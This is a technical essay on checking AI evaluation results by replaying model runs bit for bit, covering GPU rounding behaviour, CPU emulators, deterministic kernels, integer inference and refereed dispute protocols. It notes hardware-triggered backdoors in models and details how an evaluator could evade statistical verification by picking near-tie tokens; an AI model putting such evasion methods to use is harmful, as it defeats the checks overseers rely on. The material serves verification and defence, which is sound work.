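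Suppose a machine stores three significant digits, keeps one extra digit while adding, and drops any further digits instead of rounding. It has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds all four numbers in one step, it gets 1012 and stores 1010. If it takes two numbers per step, it first adds 1000 and 4, gets 1004 and stores 1000. It then adds the other two 4s to that, gets 1008 and stores 1000 again. Without the extra digit, it would drop every 4 before adding and get 1000 either way.

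Nvidia doesn't publish these details, but two research groups have worked them out by testing. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) covers 11 Nvidia GPUs, and *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers eight generations of Nvidia chips and two of AMD's. The table shows how many products each chip adds in one step and how many bits it keeps after the binary point while adding them.

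| GPU | Products per step, 16-bit inputs | Digits kept | Products per step, FP8 inputs | Digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | not supported | |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | not supported | |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100, H200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 24 | 16 | 24 |

By these rules, adding one product equal to 1 and fifteen products equal to 2^−25 gives exactly 1 on an A100, which cuts off all the small products. An H100 keeps them and gets 1 + 3 × 2^−23.

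The H200 and B200 use the same arithmetic for 16-bit inputs but not for FP8 inputs. CAISI ran the FP8 version of GLM-5.2 on both. If its server used the chips' own FP8 instructions, the same question could get different logits on the two GPUs, even if the software added the numbers in the same order.

AMD's chips differ from Nvidia's and from each other. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, found that the MI100 adds four FP16 products to the running total with no loss at all and rounds once at the end. The next generation, the MI200 series, treats extremely small FP16 numbers as zero. The MI300X rounds some intermediate results down, towards minus infinity, where Nvidia's chips cut digits off towards zero. Xie and colleagues show how much this can matter with the sum

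2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001.

The right answer is −0.000001, and a unit that rounds towards zero gives 0. One of the MI300X's FP16 instructions gives −0.25.

Khattak and colleagues conclude that software can't make such units agree. It can only avoid them or imitate them.

Chips also approximate some functions differently. Attention uses exponentials and RMSNorm uses square roots, and Nvidia's GPUs compute both with special circuits that look up values in built-in tables. Cankaya found that the results always repeat on the same type of chip but can differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two steps in the last digit. The tables depend on the chip's generation. Sines and cosines, which many models use to encode a token's position, come from software libraries, and the GPU's library doesn't always give the same result as the CPU's.

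These differences are usually tiny. But *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can be built to behave differently on different hardware, so the hardware used in the original run matters.

### Keeping or sharing the same chips

The most direct solution is to replay on the same type of chip that the evaluator used. Cankaya compared seven GPUs by running the same 1,134-token prompt through Qwen2.5-7B on each and measuring the distance between the resulting hidden states. Two versions of the A100 gave identical results, and so did two versions of the H100 and the H200. All other pairs differed.

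A verifier with H100s could therefore replay an evaluator's run on H200s, at least for this model. The H100 has less memory, though, so a model that fits on eight H200s may not fit on eight H100s. The verifier would then have to move whole layers to extra GPUs, because splitting each layer among more GPUs can change the order of addition.

Similar circuits aren't enough for exact replay. The A40 and the A100 gave different hidden states, although they belong to the same generation and Khattak and Mikaitis found that the tensor cores of the A2, a close relative of the A40, behave exactly like the A100's. The hidden states probably differed because Nvidia's library used different kernels on the two chips.

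Rivals could also share hardware by keeping a few machines of the right type in a place both can inspect until the period for disputes has passed. They wouldn't need to understand the chip's arithmetic, but each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the machines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Cankaya works, suggests repeating computations on several different trusted machines. For an exact replay, "different" could mean machines from different owners or suppliers, but they would all need either chips with the same arithmetic or software that makes up for the difference.

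### Measuring a chip from outside

A verifier without the right chip can imitate it in software if someone has worked out how the chip does arithmetic. Xie and colleagues did this without inside knowledge. To find the order of addition, they gave the chip a huge number X in one position, −X in another and the same tiny number y everywhere else. While X is in the sum, any y added to it disappears. After −X cancels X, each further y counts in full. Dividing the output by y therefore shows how many numbers the chip added after the cancellation, and moving X and −X around reveals the whole order.

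Other inputs show how many digits the chip keeps and which way it rounds. The researchers wrote a program that follows the rules they had found and compared it with the real chip on more than a million sets of random inputs per instruction. If any bit differed, they corrected the rules and tried again. The final simulator is about 2,800 lines of Python and matches all ten generations of chips bit for bit, except in how some instructions encode invalid results.

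Random tests can't cover every input. Khattak and Mikaitis point out that 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers already allow about 10^77 inputs. A user of their software found a mismatch with a real GPU, which led Khattak and Mikaitis to a previously unknown rule for extremely small products. Valpey et al. (2025) corrected several tensor core models that other researchers had published.

It helps that separate groups now get the same results. DeepSeek had reported that H100-generation chips keep 14 digits in FP8 additions, but Khattak and Mikaitis found 13, as did Xie and colleagues. For AMD's chips, Khattak and colleagues' results differed in some places from the written description of MMA-Sim's rules but matched its code. Parties who want to rely on such a model should therefore agree on a particular program rather than a description of it.

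Neither group has modelled Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. vLLM's batch-invariant mode runs on Ascend chips, but it doesn't make their output match an Nvidia GPU's bit for bit. Outsiders could probably measure an Ascend chip the same way, since they would only need access to one for long enough to run the tests.

### Cankaya's emulator

Cankaya used these hardware models to build an emulator, written in C and Python, that runs on an ordinary CPU and predicts the output of an Nvidia GPU, so the verifier doesn't need a GPU during the replay.

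The emulator starts with the tensor core. For an A100 in BF16, it computes eight exact products and aligns them in a 26-bit window, with two bits before the binary point and 24 after it. It truncates any bits outside the window, adds the products as integers, and truncates the total to FP32. Each type of GPU has its own profile, which sets the window and the number of products added together.

For the special functions, Cankaya recorded the hardware's outputs instead of trying to work out how it computes them. A 32-bit input has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a program can try them all on a real GPU. The resulting table for the exponential is 4 gigabytes.

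The emulator then has to reproduce the kernel's arithmetic. The tensor core computes a long sum in many steps, and the running total helps determine the window's position at each step, so the emulator must process the blocks in the kernel's order. It must also round to BF16 wherever the GPU writes an intermediate result to memory. Attention is harder to copy because its kernel rescales the running total whenever a higher score appears. At one point, Nvidia's compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, so the emulator must round once there, even though the source code suggests two roundings.

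The last problem is knowing which kernel the GPU used. Cankaya first copied kernels from CUTLASS, a library whose source code Nvidia publishes. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, which is closed-source and chooses among many kernels based on the shape of the matrices. He found no obvious pattern in its choices, so he queried cuBLAS for the kernel it would use for every shape the model could need and saved the results in a catalogue. This takes minutes for each type of GPU, and hundreds of thousands of shapes take up only megabytes. Each kernel he catalogued adds its numbers in one of four patterns.

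### How well the emulator matches

The tests used Qwen3-4B, a dense model with 36 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. Cankaya compared the emulator's intermediate results with those of real GPUs that ran the CUTLASS kernels:

- For the feed-forward block, he found no differences on the A100, L40, L40S or H100.
- For an attention block on an A100, with a text of 4,000 tokens, none of about 71 million numbers differed.
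- For the full model, from the input tokens to the logits, he found no differences on an A100 with texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

The full-model test is the closest to a replay, but it covered only short texts and one type of GPU. In a real evaluation, one wrong bit in an early layer could spread through every later layer, so longer texts and other GPUs need the same test.

The emulator also has to imitate the right kernel. On an L40 with 256 tokens, CUTLASS and cuBLAS gave different results for 71% of the outputs of one matrix multiplication. With the catalogue, the emulator matched cuBLAS on the A100 and L40S at all four text lengths tested, from 100 to 4,000 tokens. On the H100 it matched from 250 tokens upwards, but at 100 tokens 37.9% of one multiplication's outputs were wrong. There, cuBLAS used a kernel from nvjet, a closed family whose order of addition Cankaya hasn't worked out.

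He describes this as an edge case that disappears in longer texts. It may matter more in decode, where the matrices have few rows however long the text is and cuBLAS might often choose such kernels. The published tests cover prefill, so they don't show whether this happens in decode.

The emulator doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models such as V4 Pro. Cankaya read the code for the experts in a Qwen3 model and found no type of arithmetic that the emulator lacks. But vLLM processes the experts with its own combined kernel, and someone would have to copy that kernel's order of addition. The tests also used BF16, while many large models now run in FP8. Measurements of the matrix units in AMD's chips exist, but Cankaya hasn't built the rest of an emulator around them.

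Emulation is slow but feasible. Cankaya considers an AMD server processor running at 60% of its peak rate of 27 trillion operations per second. Three of these could recompute his sample of 3,200 requests in a day using ordinary arithmetic. He estimates that imitating the GPU's rounding would multiply the work by at least ten. At the same rates, the earlier example of 198 GPQA-Diamond answers would take one processor about nine days or ten processors about 20 hours. The comparisons between tokens in attention would add to these times.

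A government can easily get ten server processors. An emulator also works on runs that used ordinary kernels, as long as the evaluator kept a full record. The parties therefore don't have to plan in advance for a particular verifier's hardware.

### Operators with a fixed order

With advance planning, a simpler solution is to run the original test with arithmetic that gives the same bits on many kinds of chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library built for this purpose. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps computes many entries of the result in parallel but adds the products within each entry one by one, from first to last. It also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential, sine and cosine.

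RepOps works only in FP32. Nvidia's tensor cores don't accept FP32 inputs, so the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units do the calculations, and these follow IEEE 754. Two chips that follow the standard and add in the same order must get the same result. In a public demonstration, certain Llama models give the same results on a CPU and a GPU.

On an A100, inference with RepOps took about 1.6 times as long as with PyTorch for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and twice as long for one with 8 billion. On the older T4, the ratio for the smaller model was 3.2. Both RepOps and PyTorch ran in FP32 in these tests, but servers normally use 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second for BF16 on its tensor cores and 19.5 trillion for ordinary FP32. The slowdown compared with a normal server could therefore be much larger than in these tests, especially in prefill.

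FP32 can store BF16 weights without loss, so the model's abilities should hardly change. Individual answers will still differ from those of a BF16 server wherever two tokens have nearly equal scores. RepOps also supports only one GPU per run, which rules out the largest models for now.

*Verde* describes how a referee with little computing power can settle a disagreement about a computation. Suppose the evaluator and the developer both run the same computation and get different results. Each gives the referee hashes of its intermediate values, and the referee finds the first operation where the inputs matched but the outputs differed. The referee then repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the whole model. This works only if honest runs on different machines always agree in every bit, because otherwise the first difference might be harmless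 rounding.

Arun and colleagues compare RepOps with a method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh that does not control the order of addition. The method computes each operation in FP64 and rounds the result to FP32. Two chips will usually round to the same FP32 number. When the FP64 result is close to a rounding boundary, the first machine records which way it rounded so that the second can round the same way. The method made training a 1.5-billion-parameter model take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and produced 18 megabytes of rounding records per training step. Arun and colleagues object that hardware differences are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits of FP64.

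### Integer engines

Using whole numbers also makes the order of addition irrelevant, since their sums don't need rounding. Many servers already store weights as 8-bit integers, but they still multiply the results by floating-point scale factors and do other steps in floating point. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) investigates the sources of the remaining differences between kernels in such models. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) uses powers of two as scale factors. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two normally changes only its exponent, so it adds no rounding error.

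Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, goes further and removes floating point from the whole run. His engine, tritify, converts each weight once to an integer with about 19 bits of precision. It replaces exponentials with tables of integers and computes square roots with integer arithmetic. The engine still has to shorten large results after a multiplication, which could still give different results on different machines, so Karim also fixes the size of every number, the rounding rule and the treatment of overflow.

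An Apple laptop chip and an AMD server processor, which use different instruction sets, produced logits with the same hash when running Qwen2.5-0.5B on a 512-token text. A larger test used GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters. Given a question about the capital of France, three machines sharing the model and a single machine that loaded the experts from disk produced the same seven tokens, and the hashes matched after each of the 46 layers. There is less evidence for GPUs. Karim has shown a match for one matrix multiplication on an Apple GPU, but not for a whole model.

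The integer engine changes the model slightly. In the 512-token test, its top choice matched the floating-point version's at 509 positions, and the other three were near ties. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would almost certainly contain at least one different choice. In the first 16 layers of GLM-4.5-Air, 448 of 480 expert selections were the same. Karim measured agreement with the original model, not benchmark scores, so a developer could reasonably ask for proof that the integer version does as well on the disputed evaluation.

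An earlier version of tritify shows why that check matters. It used the wrong value for a small constant in one model's normalisation step, and only 45.5% of its expert selections matched the original's.

Speed is the main obstacle. A model with half a billion parameters took 11.4 seconds to process the 512 tokens, even after Karim had made the engine almost 12 times as fast as its first version. GLM-4.5-Air took more than ten minutes, including loading, to produce its seven-token answer on the three machines. Karim doesn't claim any gain in speed. The integer weights of GLM-4.5-Air also take up 427 gigabytes, about twice as much as in BF16.

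RepOps and tritify can only replay runs that originally used them. Neither could reproduce CAISI's logits for V4 Pro, because CAISI's server added and rounded numbers differently. To replay a test that was run on ordinary kernels, the verifier needs the same type of chip or an emulator that supports that chip.

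## What does a mismatch prove?

Suppose the verifier replays question 57 from the specimen record. The first 6,411 output tokens match, but token 6,412 is "but" in the record and "so" in the replay. The texts diverge from there and end in different answers. The evaluator may have tampered with the run, or one of the machines may have rounded a number differently. The mismatch alone shows only that at least one of the two runs departed from the agreed settings, or that those settings don't determine every bit of the computation.

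### Innocent and guilty explanations

The verifier should first repeat its own replay, preferably on a second machine of the same type. If its runs disagree, the mismatch is not evidence about the evaluator. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe in *EigenAI* a system for checkable inference that gave inconsistent results during testing because of faulty memory. They solved the problem by making sure the memory's error correction was on.

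If the verifier's runs agree with each other, several explanations remain.

| Cause | Innocent or guilty | What the verifier would probably find |
|---|---|---|
| Different GPU type, kernel, batch size or number of GPUs | Usually innocent | Small differences in the logits, which vanish when the verifier copies the right setting |
| Atomic additions | Innocent | Neither party can repeat its own logits |
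| Faulty memory at the evaluator | Innocent | The evaluator can't repeat its own result, but other machines agree |
| Different system prompt or prompt template | Either | Logits differ from the first output token |
| Compressed or altered weights | Either | Larger differences, from the first token of every question |
| Different seed | Either | Logits match, but the sampler picks other tokens at many positions |
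| Edited text | Guilty | Logits match up to the edit, where the recorded token is often an unlikely choice |

Three rows are marked "either" because an honest evaluator can make a mistake that looks like cheating. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B and found that some companies' outputs diverged clearly from the reference model's. Two of these companies used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. Karvonen and colleagues also mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its servers from picking the most likely tokens. An evaluation run on such a server would give a skewed result though nobody had cheated.

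The seed formula can help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice. If the recorded answer doesn't fit the seed for the first attempt at question 57 but fits the seed for the seventh, the evaluator probably ran the question several times and kept the answer it preferred.

### Finding the first difference

Once the replayed text diverges from the recorded text, later mismatches carry no information, because the model is continuing a different text. The verifier therefore gives the model the recorded text up to each position and notes which token the sampler would have picked next.

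Karvonen and colleagues did this with about a million tokens per set-up. The verifier ran vLLM on an H200, and the table shows how often it picked the recorded token when the original run differed in one respect.

| Difference in the original run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 instead of H200 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hugging Face Transformers instead of vLLM | 99% | 99% | 95% |
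| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| KV cache stored in 8 bits | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Different seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Most tokens match even with the wrong seed, because at most positions the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a match rate of 95 or 96% could come from either a legitimate software change or a compressed cache.

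The record also contains a hash of the model's internal values for every thousandth output token, which gives more precise evidence. Suppose the verifier feeds the recorded text to the model instead of sampling new tokens, and the hashes for tokens 6,000 and 7,000 both match. The two machines then almost certainly did the same arithmetic in between. They would then have had the same logits at token 6,412, so the mismatch there must come from the sampling. Either the evaluator used another seed or temperature, or someone changed the token and let the model continue from there.

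If the hashes match at token 6,000 but differ at token 7,000, the arithmetic differed somewhere between the two. Both parties can then rerun that stretch and hash the hidden state at every token. At the first token whose hash differs, they compare the output of each layer, then each operation within the first layer that differs.

The operation where the difference starts is a clue to its cause. A matrix multiplication with identical inputs but different weights points to altered weights. A difference that starts when the server adds numbers across GPUs suggests a different number of GPUs. In Cankaya's rough ranking of the effects he saw, the number format of the weights matters most, followed by the attention software and the type of GPU. The batch size, the number of GPUs sharing a layer and the choice between prefill and decode matter less. The effects are roughly additive, and each correction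 he made while building his emulator reduced the remaining error. A verifier can therefore correct one suspected setting at a time and check whether the distance shrinks.

### A referee who repeats one operation

This search needs both parties to cooperate, and either could lie about its intermediate values. The refereed search in *Verde* guards against this. Arun and colleagues designed it mainly for disputes about training but say that it extends directly to inference, where a step could be the pass that produces one token.

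1. Both parties start from inputs they agree on and send the referee a hash of their final state. If the hashes match, there is no dispute.
2. Each party sends hashes from a series of checkpoints, for example 20. The referee finds the last checkpoint where they agree. The parties then rerun only the stretch after it, with closer checkpoints, until a single step remains.
3. For that step, each party lists all the model's operations in a fixed order, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. A Merkle tree ties the list to the hash that the party sent earlier, so it can't change its story. The referee looks for the first entry where the lists differ.
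4. Both parties reveal that entry, and the referee decides who is wrong.

With 20 checkpoints per round, four rounds are enough to find one token among 18,250. The reruns add up to 1/20 + 1/400 + …, or about 5% of the original computation.

The referee's decision depends on which part of the entry differs. If the parties name different operations, the referee checks the agreed description of the model. If they used different inputs, each must show where its input came from, either with a Merkle proof that the input belongs to the agreed starting values or by pointing to an earlier operation whose output both accepted. The referee has to repeat the operation only if the inputs match and the outputs don't.

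The referee accepts the honest result if at least one party is honest. If both are dishonest, it exposes one of them but may accept the other's false result. Rival states could use a third country as referee, since even the largest operations need only dozens of megabytes of memory when split up. For a run on tensor cores, the referee would also need the right chip or a program that imitates it bit for bit.

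*Verde* identifies the party that departed from the agreed program, but not its motive. An evaluator who honestly used a newer attention kernel would lose the dispute just like one who had altered the weights. The parties should also count the sampler as an operation, so that an edited token shows up as a sampler that received the right logits and returned the wrong token.

### Allowing for rounding

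In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) use a similar search but accept small differences. They object that exact replay gives up the chip makers' tuned libraries and requires developers to rewrite many operations. In their protocol, the challenger looks for the first part of the model whose output differs by more than a set threshold, and the parties then divide that part until one operation remains.

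*TAO* has two ways to judge that operation. One uses a worst-case limit on rounding error, calculated from the rules of IEEE 754. In the other, a committee with an honest majority applies a threshold based on differences measured between four types of GPU. For language models, the measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case limits.

Yao and colleagues also attacked their own system, trying to change the model's output by adding errors small enough to pass the checks. They never succeeded against the measured thresholds, even after tripling them. Against the worst-case limits alone, they succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B. The tests used FP32, and the worst-case limits assume standard rounding, which tensor cores don't follow.

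### Scoring each token

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, needs only the output tokens and the seed. The verifier forces the recorded tokens and repeats the Gumbel-Max sampling at each position. Let c be the recorded token and v the token that the verifier's sampler picks. The score is

δ = (ℓ_v + T × g_v) − (ℓ_c + T × g_c),

where ℓ is a token's logit, g its random noise and T the temperature.

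In the earlier three-token example, A had a total of 2.30, B 2.31 and C −0.20, so the verifier picks B. If the record also has B, the score is 0. If it has A, the score is 0.01, and a tiny rounding difference could explain the mismatch. If it has C, the score is 2.51, which is much harder to explain by rounding. If the verifier's top-k or top-p filter has removed the recorded token, the score would be infinite, so the verifier uses a fixed maximum instead.

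The verifier then averages the scores over many tokens. If the average is above a threshold, the verifier rejects the hypothesis that harmless numerical noise explains all the differences.

To set the threshold, the verifier needs scores from runs known to be honest. Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs on A100s and H200s, on one GPU and on four. They then used AUC to measure how well the scores separated honest runs from faulty ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

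For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9993 from 300 tokens. The AUC for only those thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches was 0.977 from 300 tokens, and it took 1,000 tokens to reach 1.0000. A wrong seed was easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.9999 from 100 tokens.

The method did much worse at detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. With both GPU types in the honest pool, the AUC for this model was only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens, and with the false alarm rate kept below 1%, the method was no better than guessing. When the verifier used the same GPU type and set-up as the original run, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. Pooling different machines increases the variation among honest runs, which makes small departures harder to detect.

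People can also dispute which runs count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Hugging Face's software produced differences about as large as those from an 8-bit cache, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main pool. They say users have to decide whether such differences are acceptable noise. Rival governments might well decide differently, especially after seeing which choice would clear the evaluator.

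### Checking internal values or whole distributions

Other methods compare the model's internal values, which takes far fewer tokens to detect compressed weights than comparing the tokens themselves. In Activation-DiFR, the evaluator multiplies the hidden state by a random matrix that both parties know. This reduces thousands of numbers to a few, and the verifier measures how far these are from the ones it computes itself. Two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999.

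*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 128 largest values of the last hidden state, because large values change least when the order of addition changes. It stores these in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and checks them against fixed thresholds. It made no errors in tests with different models, GPUs and attention kernels, and it detected a hidden instruction to praise tacos. It might also detect a hidden instruction to answer badly. Ong and colleagues warn that small changes to prompts or weights are harder to detect, and that 8-bit inference is difficult to tell from 16-bit.

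Neither method can show that the model wrote the text. An evaluator could edit an answer, run the edited text through the right model and save internal values that match perfectly. Hashes of hidden states have the same weakness, so the verifier has to check the sampler's choices too.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect many answers from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, then test statistically whether both sets come from the same distribution. The test uses no internal values or seeds. With about 10 answers per prompt, it detected changes such as compression or watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models.

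Cai and colleagues got weaker results from this test. It detected compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and they warn that differences between inference programs can cause false results. The test could show that a service usually runs a different model, but not whether a particular answer in an evaluation is genuine, because any answer the model might plausibly give is consistent with its distribution.

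### When a few answers decide the score

Karvonen and colleagues agree that exact comparison is simple when the model, software and hardware are fixed and the kernels are batch-invariant. They expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real services use many kinds of GPU and software. Cankaya objects that any tolerance for mismatches can hide cheating, so he would rely on a full record and a pass-or-fail check.

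A close score is a hard test for both positions. Suppose an evaluator wants to change four of 198 answers from right to wrong by swapping in answers generated from other seeds. Token-DiFR should catch this, because each answer has thousands of tokens, enough for the verifier to test every answer separately instead of averaging over the whole evaluation.

The evaluator could also change only the final letter of each answer. One token hardly affects an average over 18,250 tokens, so the verifier has to look at individual scores. But honest runs contain high scores too. In the tests with Qwen3-8B, the verifier's filter removed about one honest token in 2,000, even when both sides used H200s. At that rate, it would remove about nine tokens from an honest answer of 18,250. The position of the mismatch is more informative. After long reasoning that ends in C, the model is usually almost certain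 to write C, so a recorded B would be very hard to explain by rounding.

An evaluator can cheat more subtly by using near ties to get a wrong answer. It runs the question, picks a position where the two best totals are almost equal, takes the second-best token and lets the model continue. If the model still reaches the right answer, the evaluator tries another near tie. For a question that the model gets right 80% of the time, about five attempts would be enough if each were independent. The resulting answer would contain one extra mismatch with a score near zero. At an honest mismatch rate of 1%, the verifier would already expect about 180 mismatches in an answer of this length.

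Token-DiFR has almost no chance of detecting this, while an exact replay detects it at the first changed token. Cankaya's objection to tolerance is therefore sound when a score depends on a few answers. But his alternative requires a complete record and software that produces the same output each time a run is repeated. If the set-up had failed the Duke tests, an exact check could reject an honest run. The statistical methods would still be useful in that case, because they could rule out compressed weights or a wrong seed, but they couldn't resolve a dispute over a difference of four answers.

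An exact check also limits how much of the score is in doubt. If 12 of 198 answers fail to match but nine get the same mark in the replay, only three marks are in dispute, or about 1.5 percentage points. The parties may not need to find the cause of the mismatches if no conclusion depends on those three marks. With a noisy replay, nearly every long answer contains mismatches, so the verifier can't narrow the dispute this way.

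### A committee that compares bytes

EigenAI applies the exact standard to a commercial service. The operator runs a request on a fixed type of GPU with a fixed seed, then publishes the encrypted request and output with a signed receipt. If anyone challenges the result within a set period, a committee reruns the request. Each member does this in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement of the code and data it used.

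Each committee member votes on whether its output matches the published one byte for byte. If at least two thirds find a match, the result stands. Otherwise, the operator loses money it had deposited, and the committee's majority output replaces the operator's.

Alves and colleagues tested the system with 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 machines. They hashed the prompt, logits and tokens of each run, and all 10,000 runs matched. Changing the batch size by up to 20% or running other work on the GPUs made no difference. None of the outputs matched between an A100 and an H100, so committee members need the same type of GPU as the operator. With batches of eight, the deterministic kernels increased total response time by about 1.8% compared with Nvidia's cuBLAS.

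The system treats every mismatch as the operator's fault, so an undetected memory error could cost an honest operator its deposit. It doesn't yet cover agents that call outside tools, but Alves and colleagues plan to add signed logs of those calls.

The voting rule would be a problem between rival states. Alves and colleagues assume that members holding at least two thirds of the committee's voting power are honest. If each side appointed half the members and could control their votes, either side could reject the other's honest results. *Verde* avoids this problem because it needs only one honest party and a referee that both sides trust to repeat a single operation.

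## Who can run the replay if the weights are secret?

A replay needs the exact weights of the tested model. Anyone can download the weights of the Chinese models that CAISI tested. But many developers keep their weights secret, and handing them to a rival's verifier would mean giving away the model. A state would be even less willing to hand over a model that its military uses.

The questions may be secret too, as with CAISI's PortBench, because a developer who sees them can train its next model on them. But the model's owner has a reason to want to see them, because the answers may be sensitive. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test of whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The answer could reveal a weakness of the owner's military.

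The table compares four ways to check a run without giving the verifier the weights.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | What the verifier must trust | What the weight holder must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weight holder replays the run while the verifier watches | On the holder's machines | That those machines really compute the answers | That the observers copy nothing |
| Replay on a machine that both sides control | Inside the shared machine | Hardware and software that its experts have inspected | The same |
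| Replay in a trusted execution environment | In encrypted memory | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering | The same |
| A cryptographic proof instead of a replay | On the holder's machines | The mathematics and, in some systems, a set-up procedure | That the proof reveals nothing about the weights |

### What a commitment to the weights shows

In the specimen record, the developer deposits a hash of the weights before the run. The replay machine hashes the weights it loads, and the verifier compares the two hashes. If they match, the verifier knows that the machine loaded the weights the developer committed to, without having seen them.

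The hashes alone don't show that the original run used that file. An evaluator could deposit the hash of the agreed weights and then run weaker ones. If a replay with the committed weights reproduces the recorded logits bit for bit, the original run almost certainly used those weights, or ones that differ only in parts that didn't affect the logits, such as an expert that received no tokens.

Neither check covers any other computer. A developer could commit to one model, let a rival replay its test, and serve a different model to its customers or its army. This can happen without deceit, since Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model after giving it to outside evaluators and before releasing it.

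Under one proposal, secure hardware would hash the weights and the inference code during the evaluation and again in deployment, so that an inspector could compare the hashes and check that the deployed model is the one tested. This works only on machines the inspector knows about, and even a harmless update to the weights makes the hashes differ. After an update, a cryptographically secured version history might show that the deployed model is the tested one with a few changes.

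An inspector with access to the deployed model could also repeat the tests and compare the scores, though similar scores are weak evidence that the weights are the same. Intelligence agencies could look for signs that a state is using far more capable models than it has declared. Scher and Thiergart expect such use to be difficult to detect if the state uses the models for AI development or cyber operations.

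### Replay on the weight holder's machines

The simplest arrangement is for the weight holder to run the replay while the verifier's inspectors watch. Scher and Thiergart list inspectors as one option when secure hardware isn't available. They warn that inspectors need enough access to be sure which model is running, and that this access creates a security risk.

The weight holder could also fake an exact replay. It may already have the recorded outputs, and a program that only printed them would match every bit. The inspectors could prevent this by wiping the machine, installing the server software themselves and accepting only the weights from the holder. If the holder committed to the weights before the parties drew the seed, the weights file can't contain a copy of answers that depend on that seed. At temperature 0 the seed has no effect, so a holder who knew the questions in advance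 could have hidden the answers in the file.

The weight holder would still own the hardware. Harack and colleagues warn that a competent state with unrestricted physical access to a machine may be able to defeat any controls built into it.

### Machines that both sides control

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes "trusted clusters", small groups of machines that both sides guard. Such a cluster can take in a lot of information but let only a little out. One side would supply the weights and the other the questions, and the cluster would report whether the replay matched.

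Even if the cluster reported a match or mismatch for each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond answers, it would release only 198 bits, while the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes. Baker and colleagues argue that a developer could therefore accept a test without seeing the questions. The approved program could also let the test run the model without letting it read individual weights.

Even a one-bit answer can reveal a secret if the question is well chosen, as in the camouflage example. Harack and colleagues suggest letting assessors from neutral states see the secret questions, or developing public software to screen the questions, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

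Limiting what leaves the cluster also makes a mismatch harder to investigate, because finding where the replay first differs from the original run requires the model's internal values. The parties could run that search inside the cluster too, and release only the name of the operation where the difference began.

The cluster can be small, since replaying GPQA-Diamond takes only a few GPU-hours even for a large model. Finding chips that both sides trust is harder. Baker and colleagues describe how a state could inspect chips made by a rival. The state would take a random sample, strip each chip layer by layer, scan the layers with an electron microscope and compare them with the published design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the inspection destroys it. The state would also have to check the design itself for backdoors. Cankaya's emulator could make this easier by letting ordinary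 processors stand in for the GPUs, if the two sides can agree on a processor.

Harack and colleagues add that a weight holder might want a delay between the run and the check, so that its secrets are less valuable by the time they enter the machine. A delay doesn't weaken an exact replay if the parties keep the weights, the record and either suitable hardware or an emulator.

### Trusted execution environments

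A trusted execution environment, or enclave, encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a secret key. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* lists three checks on this signed statement, called an attestation. The signature must trace back to the chip's maker, the hash must match the approved software, and the statement must include a new number from the verifier to show that the statement isn't a copy of an old one.

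If the original run was in an enclave, the attestation may make a replay unnecessary, because it can show which weights, questions and code produced the result. If the original run used ordinary servers, the verifier can replay it in an enclave, as EigenAI's committee members do, but a CPU enclave would need an emulator to reproduce a GPU's output bit for bit. Nvidia's H100 GPU has a confidential mode, but in 2024 Scher and Thiergart reported that it worked on only one GPU at a time. That limit would rule out an exact replay of a run that split each layer across eight GPUs.

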